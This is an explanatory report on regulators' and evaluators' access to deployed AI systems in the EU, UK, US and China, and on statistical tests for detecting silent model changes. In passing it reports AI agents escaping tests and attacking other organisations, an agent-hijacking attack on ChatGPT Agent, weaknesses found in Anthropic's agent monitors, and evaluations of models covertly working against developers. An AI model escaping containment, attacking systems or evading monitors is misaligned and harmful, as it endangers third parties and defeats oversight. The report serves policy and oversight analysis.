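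An evaluator might see the system prompt while evaluating a model, particularly with access to the hosting infrastructure. However, the regulation ties access to the elements of the model needed for the evaluation. A provider could object if the Commission used a model evaluation mainly to supervise the product around the model. The Commission and national authorities have to rely on other provisions to supervise the product.

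| Provision | What it covers | Who obtains information | What they can obtain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 75 and 75a | Systems from the same provider or group as the underlying model; systems built into very large platforms and search engines | The AI Office | Answers to requests, interviews, inspections of premises | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 72 | High-risk systems | The provider | Data on performance throughout the system's life | Postponed |
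| AI Act, Article 74 | High-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | Documentation and data sets; source code under stricter conditions | Access to high-risk systems awaits the postponed rules |
| Digital Services Act, Article 72 | Very large platforms and search engines | The Commission | Access to databases and algorithms, with explanations | Applies |

Under Article 75, as amended in 2026, the AI Office supervises both a model and a chatbot built on it if the same company provides both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If a software supplier builds a hospital's chatbot on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises only the model, and a national authority supervises the chatbot. If that chatbot's behaviour suddenly changed, it might take both regulators to establish whether the change came from the model or from the supplier's software. Article 89 allows companies that build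 on a model to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, so the supplier can help.

The AI Office can send a simple request or a formal decision about the systems it supervises. According to Mondaq's summary, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The new Article 75a lets officials inspect premises and interview people. These are strong tools for reconstructing who changed a prompt and why, but the summary does not mention a permanent technical connection to the system.

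The usefulness of investigative powers also depends on the legal duties they enforce. In December 2026, the main duties for ordinary chatbots are transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and avoiding the practices the Act bans. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since December 2 the bans have included systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. A provider that loosened an image filter could turn a lawful system into a banned one without changing the model's weights. It would be much harder to apply any of these rules to a prompt that made a chatbot flatter its users.

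High-risk systems, such as those used in education or credit scoring, will have stricter duties. Article 72 comes closest to continuous monitoring, but the provider, rather than the regulator, must collect and analyse the data. Under Article 74, national authorities can examine documentation and data sets, remotely if necessary. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if tests and other checks have proved insufficient. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

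In the meantime, companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice commit to monitoring their most advanced models after release, giving independent evaluators access for that purpose, and updating their safety reports to the AI Office. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign at all. The Code is voluntary, but the Act's obligations apply to companies whether or not they sign.

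Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Code lists the stages at which companies must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant. A provider can therefore comply while revealing little. Her argument is about safety judgments in general, but it applies especially to updates. A company that underestimates an update, as OpenAI did in April 2025, may see no reason to report it under the Code.

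The Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms, contains the power closest to standing access. Under its Article 72 (unrelated to Article 72 of the AI Act), the Commission may monitor whether very large platforms and search engines comply with the Act, and may order them to give access to their databases and algorithms and explain them. It doesn't have to begin an evaluation of a specific model first. But the Commission may use this power only to enforce the Digital Services Act, and the power does not cover a chatbot outside a designated platform or search engine.

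EU platform law can cover a chatbot built into a platform, as Grok is built into X. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok, after manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. The images were already circulating by then, so the case is not an example of monitoring that caught a change early. Help Net Security's account mentions no live access to Grok.

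### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. This would have helped regulators follow the model's deployment, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had not yet decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency or another department would receive the access. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. A spokesman said it was too early to speculate about access to that model and avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for it. In July, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) still described the Commission as relying on negotiated access.

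The Commission first used its new powers on August 24, when the AI Office sent out formal requests for information. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model providers, and Wright (2026) also gives it in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq's summary gives August 29, which can't be the date of the first requests because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26 that they had gone out that week, and Borak (2026) quoted a spokesman's confirmation the same day.

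The AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. It asked some of the most advanced developers about security, the access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Learning how companies monitor their deployed systems is useful, but it is very different from the AI Office monitoring those systems itself.

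Accounts differ on how binding the requests were. They were titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv reports that a company would face a fine only after ignoring a second request. The German-language agency report *KI-Angriffe*, however, describes them as binding. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients.

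The Commission asked further questions in the autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the two companies had told the Commission about these incidents before making them public, so the regulator learned of them from the companies and not from its own monitoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

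There is no public sign that the AI Office had opened an evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, from unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Uuk's summary of the AI Board's November 18 meeting doesn't mention a consultation on an evaluation, though the Board could have discussed one confidentially. In an open letter that month, several civil society groups urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The Commission may still do so, since information requests are the required first step towards an evaluation on the first ground.

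Staffing limits how many evaluations the AI Office could run and, even more tightly, how many models it could monitor continuously. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. If all 72 worked only on supervising the 30 or more companies that received requests, there would be fewer than two and a half people for each. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Soares reports that these still depended on the 2027 budget, although an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV's site, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, presents the expansion as already under way. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, suggests concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models, which seems sensible with so few staff.

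Hungary wants to go further and place EU experts inside AI laboratories. It circulated an informal discussion paper in October 2026, and its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers on December 1. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) describes a Frontier AI Safety Team that would join companies' work during development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a dangerous model. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* adds that the evaluators would be independent and pass security checks in advance. Finland and Estonia have separately called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

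Tanács argues that companies' voluntary promises are not enough and that governments must take over such initiatives. A resident team would avoid much of the delay in Article 92, because its members would already be in place when a concern arose. But the proposal has no legal force, and few of the most advanced laboratories are in Europe, so it would need either a new legal basis or the companies' cooperation. The proposal also focuses on the period before release. Unless the team kept its access afterwards, it would be no better placed than anyone else to notice that an employee had rewritten a deployed system's prompt.

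## Access in the United Kingdom, the United States and China

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced AI models, including unreleased ones, mainly under voluntary agreements with the companies. Since September 2026, leading American companies have also promised to give private evaluators access. China has binding rules for chatbots offered to the public.

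| Arrangement | Who gets access | To what | When | Legal footing | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testers | Models, non-public tools, details of safeguards | Before and after release | Voluntary agreements | Yes, while the company agrees |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government testers | Models, sometimes without safeguards; at least one whole product | Before and after release | Voluntary agreements | Yes, while the company agrees |
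| White House accord | A private auditor or evaluator | The company's controls and monitoring | No common timetable | Voluntary pledge | The controls cover deployment |
| Anthropic's evaluators | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | From one chapter of a report to employee-like access | METR since October 2026 | Agreements with the company | Possible, but without customer data |
| OpenAI's assessors | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | Selected models, tests and records | Pilots announced in November 2026 | Agreements with the company | Mostly outside the first phase |
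| Chinese chatbot rules | Government officials | Answers to test questions; explanations of data and algorithms | Before launch, with inspections possible later | Binding rules | Yes, but with no fixed schedule of retests |

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it in 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justifies state testing on the grounds that developers' own safety research follows no common standard and that some national security tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. But the Institute isn't a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation.

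In September 2025, the AI Security Institute said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it the in-depth access its evaluations needed, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A tester who knows how a filter works has a better chance of telling whether the filter or the model caused a failure.

The Institute has published tests of models before and after their release. Its first results, in May 2024, covered five unnamed models that were already public. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These reports describe particular versions at particular times. They are useful for later comparison, but they aren't repeated measurements of the service people use.

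In December 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, agreed to work more closely with the Institute. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* covers this work as well as scientific and economic cooperation. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes a further memorandum on "foundational security and safety research". Joint research may well improve the Institute's tests, but it is not a commitment to let officials recheck a chatbot after every update.

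### The US federal testing centre

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST, the agreements cover research, evaluations before release and assessments after deployment, and CAISI has renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

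Developers may give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing such models is a sensible way to find out what a model could do if someone defeated its filters, but testers learn less about the deployed system, which runs with those filters. If a provider weakened a filter after release, a test of the unfiltered model would give the same result as before.

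The centre has also tested a complete product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a collaboration on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and act on websites for its user. The centre's team had early access, which helped it understand the system's architecture, and later found two new security vulnerabilities in the released version. The team at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. But when it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

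This is good evidence that voluntary access can continue after release and reveal faults that matter to users. The faults lay partly in the software around the model, so testing the model alone could have missed them. However, the testing was a search for security flaws in one product. To detect changes in behaviour, the centre would have to repeat the same tests on later versions, and the company would have to keep cooperating.

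The federal government may have more influence over released models than these agreements suggest. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) says that the government had Anthropic's Fable 5 switched off in June 2026 and later allowed it back. If this is right, officials could stop a deployed model, but they could not necessarily monitor its behaviour while it was running.

### The White House accord

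On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies committed to these controls:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as intended) during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
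- **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that somebody fixes any faults.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** The outsider independently assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).
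- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The signatories will meet to develop standards, and say it may later make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

The most useful part of the accord for detecting changes is the promise to monitor models during deployment and have an outsider check the monitoring. An auditor who asked why Anthropic's tests had missed the routing fault of 2025 would probably have learned a lot. But the auditor's reports go to the company's directors, and the accord gives the government no right to read them or to examine the system.

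### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic had already promised more than this on September 12, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who hold equity in the company. Accenture is so large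 that it probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is much stronger. The company announced on October 15 that METR's team had started to receive access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

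METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and the company can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. METR had much less freedom to publish a few months earlier, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post (METR, 2026).

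Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. It is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that review.

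Some of the restrictions stem from Anthropic's concern about leaks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the case is strong enough. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from its other researchers, including those working with Anthropic on other projects.

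Access of this kind can reveal weaknesses that querying a chatbot can't. In March 2026, before the embedded arrangement, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. With a continuing presence, METR could check whether the company had fixed such weaknesses and whether later changes had introduced others.

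The exclusion of customer data matters most for monitoring deployed systems. It protects users' privacy but presumably keeps METR from reading the conversations in which a fault like the 2025 routing error would appear. The team could still examine deployment records and internal tests, or ask an engineer why complaints had risen. This access to the organisation is valuable, but it does not include live access to what users receive.

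### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, introduced four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. The assignments are quite specific:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
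- **Goodfire** will study models' internal workings during training, primarily to help OpenAI's researchers correct faults. It will also publish findings.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- **Transluce** will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Under these terms, Transluce staff get six weeks of access from early December to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer), along with selected tests and a large number of transcripts from training and testing. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce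 will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the workspace and equipment.

Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions of non-public information. It can't publish results about internal-only models, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-like access.

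Critics therefore accused OpenAI of retreating from Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. The team can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

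OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The reply is a reasonable defence of starting with pilots, but it doesn't answer the complaint that they fall short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but observes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

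A dispute over dismissals made the restrictions on conversations more contentious. OpenAI had dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal are less likely to tell an assessor about an undocumented change.

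Even generous access is of limited use without enough time and people. METR staff and another outside researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A live feed from a service with millions of users would produce far more material.

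OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. They may reveal dangerous tendencies before the public encounters them, which could well be the more urgent task after the Hugging Face attack. However, they are not designed to detect later changes to ChatGPT.

### State laws on reporting and audits

American state laws are binding, but they mostly require developers to report information rather than give officials direct access. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess developers and publish annual reports.

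The duty to report incidents could give New York early notice of a serious failure, but many changes in behaviour would not count as safety incidents. Anthropic's routing fault, for example, made answers worse for weeks without causing the kind of catastrophe the law is meant to prevent.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor may see evidence that a developer wouldn't publish, but an audit doesn't give state officials a right to inspect the system. Because the audits are yearly, an auditor would have to rely on stored records to find faults as brief as Grok's in July 2025.

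Two California bills concern AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and independence. Such rules could address the conflicts of interest that critics see in Anthropic's choice of Accenture, but they wouldn't give a regulator access to a deployed system.

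### China's tests for public chatbots

China requires official scrutiny before launch for public generative AI services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exclude systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

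The assessment relies heavily on test questions. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set out the procedure, and a national standard replaced the document in November 2025. The provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, ranging from content that threatens state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It then draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the system's answers must be acceptable.

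A chatbot could pass that test by refusing to answer anything difficult, so the provider also needs two smaller sets of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of at least 300. The other contains questions on sensitive subjects that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%.

These thresholds measure whether a system is acceptable but are poor at detecting change. A chatbot whose share of acceptable answers fell from 98% to 91% after an update would pass both times, even though its rate of unacceptable answers had more than quadrupled.

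Chinese officials also do some of the testing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, were putting batches of questions to companies' models and reviewing their training data.

Article 19 of the Interim Measures allows the authorities to inspect services after launch. Providers must cooperate, explain their training data and algorithms, and give the necessary technical and data support. Separate rules on algorithms give a provider ten working days to update its registration when the registered details change. TC260-003 also requires the provider to repeat its own security assessment after an important update. The Interim Measures set no timetable for officials to retest a chatbot, and it is unclear how often they do.

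### Standing and live access

China's inspection power comes closest to a legal right of standing access, because it applies to services already in use and has no expiry date, but it isn't an established programme of repeated testing. The British and American institutes can return to a model after release, and their relationships with developers may work much like standing access in practice, but a company can end its cooperation. None of these arrangements is publicly known to give a public authority live access to what a deployed system is doing for its users. METR's team at Anthropic has the most continuous access, but it is private and can't see customer data.

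## Detecting by queries that a system has changed

A public authority with no live access can still send a deployed system the same questions on two dates and compare the answers, as any customer could. Some answers will differ even if the system has not changed, so the tester has to distinguish a real change from chance variation. Statisticians treat this as a two-sample problem: they test whether two batches of outputs, such as one from March and one from June, came from the same probability distribution.

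### False alarms, power and AUC

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing has changed. For a tester with a fixed set of inputs, this means

$$H_0:\quad p_{\text{March}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{June}}(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ in the set}$$

The tester computes a test statistic, a number that is larger the more the two batches differ, and then calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a number at least that large. If the p-value is below a threshold set in advance, often 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and treats the system as changed.

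Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, an unchanged system sets off an alarm one time in twenty. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change, and it depends on the size of the change and the number of queries. A test with 77% power misses nearly one change in four, so the absence of an alarm is good evidence of stability only if the power is high. A stricter limit produces fewer false alarms but also lowers the power.

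Researchers often compare methods by their AUC, the area under a curve that plots power against the false-alarm rate for every possible limit. It equals the probability that a changed system gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC summarizes a method's overall quality fairly well, but it is a poor guide to performance at the very low false-alarm rates an hourly monitor would need.

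### Comparing sampled texts

The most direct approach is to compare the system's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) was written to check whether companies that host Meta's Llama models serve the published weights, but the same test can also compare one endpoint's answers at two dates.

Looking for identical answers doesn't get far. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the number of possible 50-token answers is astronomical, and a small sample may contain no duplicates at all. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. They average this similarity over pairs of answers from the first batch, over pairs from the second, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each. The test statistic is

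$$D=\bar k_{11}+\bar k_{22}-2\,\bar k_{12}$$

where $\bar k_{11}$ and $\bar k_{22}$ are the averages within the batches and $\bar k_{12}$ is the average for mixed pairs. Suppose that two March answers agree at 20 positions on average, two June answers also at 20, and a March answer and a June answer at only 17. Then $D=20+20-34=6$. If the system had not changed, the mixed pairs would agree about as often as the others and $D$ would be close to zero.

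To find out whether 6 is large, the tester can use a permutation test. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new batches and recomputes $D$, then repeats this many times. If nothing has changed, the labels "March" and "June" carry no information, and the true split should look like any random one. The p-value is the share of random splits with a $D$ at least as large as the true split's.

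Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages as prompts, with an average of ten answers to each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power was 77.4% against compression and watermarking (hiding a statistical mark in the text). It was much weaker when the altered model stored its weights at half precision, a mild and common form of compression. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code from the answers to Wikipedia prompts. Fine-tuning for one purpose tends to leave traces elsewhere, which is encouraging for a regulator that can't guess what a provider will change.

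In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine hosting companies and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. They counted an endpoint as deviating only if it differed from both the full-precision and the half-precision versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

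### Comparing log probabilities

Each sampled token reveals only which way one random draw fell. An endpoint that returns log probabilities reveals part of the distribution behind the draw, so a tester needs far fewer tokens. Chauvin and colleagues built their 2025 method, log probability tracking, on this difference. The procedure is short:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Endpoints that support this usually return between 5 and 20 of them.
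2. Repeat this $N$ times at each date, because the log probabilities fluctuate slightly even on an unchanged system.
3. If a token is missing from one reply but present in others, give it the lowest log probability in that reply.
4. Average the log probability of each token at each date, and compute the average distance between the two sets of averages.

The statistic is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

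where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ at the two dates and $n$ is the number of different tokens seen. For example, if three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 on Monday and −0.55, −1.10 and −3.30 on Friday, then $S=(0.05+0.10+0.30)/3=0.15$. The permutation test works as before. With $B$ random splits of the pooled replies, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf 1\{S^{(b)}\ge S\}$$

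which is simply the share of splits whose statistic $S^{(b)}$ reaches the real one. If 4 splits in 1,000 reach 0.15, the p-value is 0.004 and the tester has good reason to think that the system changed.

The single-letter prompt "x" could reveal a change in how a model answers medical questions, because fine-tuning and compression usually alter all the weights and so have some effect on the response to almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts and found that the longest, at 33 tokens, gave an AUC only about one percentage point higher than the shortest.

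They also built a benchmark, TinyChange, to measure how small a change each method can detect. It produces 58 variants of each model: some fine-tuned normally, some fine-tuned with LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights), some with a fraction of the weights deleted, and some with random noise added to the weights. The fine-tuning examples came from real conversations with GPT-4, which resemble what these models already produce and so make the change hard to notice. Five open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights gave a total of 290 variants. The comparison included Model Equality Testing and a simpler method that asks 100 multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra and tracks the accuracy on each.

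| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Share of weights deleted before detection became reliable | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 1/2 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |

The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap considerably, so the difference in overall AUC is less certain than the difference in price. The low score for Model Equality Testing doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' results, since many of the changes in TinyChange are much smaller than the ones they tested.

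The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices, and the token counts show that they cover only one round of queries an hour. The benchmark's tests compare two samples of ten rounds each, so a monitor on this budget would need ten hours to collect a new sample.

Price matters a lot to researchers but should matter much less to a regulator. DailyBench, an earlier project that ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Asking 30 endpoints the algebra questions for a year would cost about $10,000, far less than one official's salary. A cheap method is useful to a regulator mainly because it can cover many more endpoints, regions and accounts.

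All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA. In one test model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. But these updates were deliberately small. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used LoRA with a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) 100 times higher, and their method detected the change within the first pass through 500 training examples. Light fine-tuning is therefore hard to detect if it barely changes the model, but using LoRA doesn't by itself make a change hard to detect.

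Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Because nobody outside the companies knew the true number, the researchers counted a change only when the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule must have excluded many small changes. However, two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, so the number of separate events is probably slightly lower.

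Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. This is partly because such models dominated the sample, with OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure supplying only 37 of the 189 endpoints. But the other endpoints also changed more often, with 34 changes in about 32 endpoint-years of observation. That is roughly four times the rate for the three companies' endpoints, which had 3 changes in about 11 endpoint-years. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. The ratio is rough because there were so few changes, but it suggests that publishing a model's weights gives users little assurance about what a host serves.

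### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which gets much of the sensitivity of log-probability methods from ordinary text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two possible next tokens have almost exactly the same score.

The mathematics is easiest with only two candidate tokens. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by $d$, the softmax formula gives the first token the probability

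$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If the scores are tied, $d=0$ and each token appears half the time at any positive temperature. Now suppose that an update raises $d$ by 0.01, a tiny amount.

| Temperature | First token's probability, starting from a tie | First token's probability, starting from a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
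| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | No visible change from 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | No visible change from 100% |

At a temperature of 1, a tester would need hundreds of thousands of queries to detect the change reliably. At 0.001, a handful is enough, because a token that used to appear half the time almost never appears after the change. On a prompt where one token is much more likely than the others, lowering the temperature instead hides the change completely.

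The same conclusion follows from the ratio of signal to noise. For a small change $\delta$ in the gap, one draw has

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

At a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4, so the ratio equals $\delta^2/4T^2$ and grows without limit as $T$ falls to zero. Away from a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-d/T}$, which is much faster than $T^2$, so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove this for a full vocabulary and for almost every direction in which the weights could move.

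Exact ties turned out to be common, even though two real numbers should almost never be exactly equal. Computers round the scores, and small fluctuations in the serving hardware can push either token ahead, so a border input can give different answers at a temperature of zero. These fluctuations presumably also limit the method's sensitivity in practice, since a change much smaller than the noise wouldn't determine which token scores higher.

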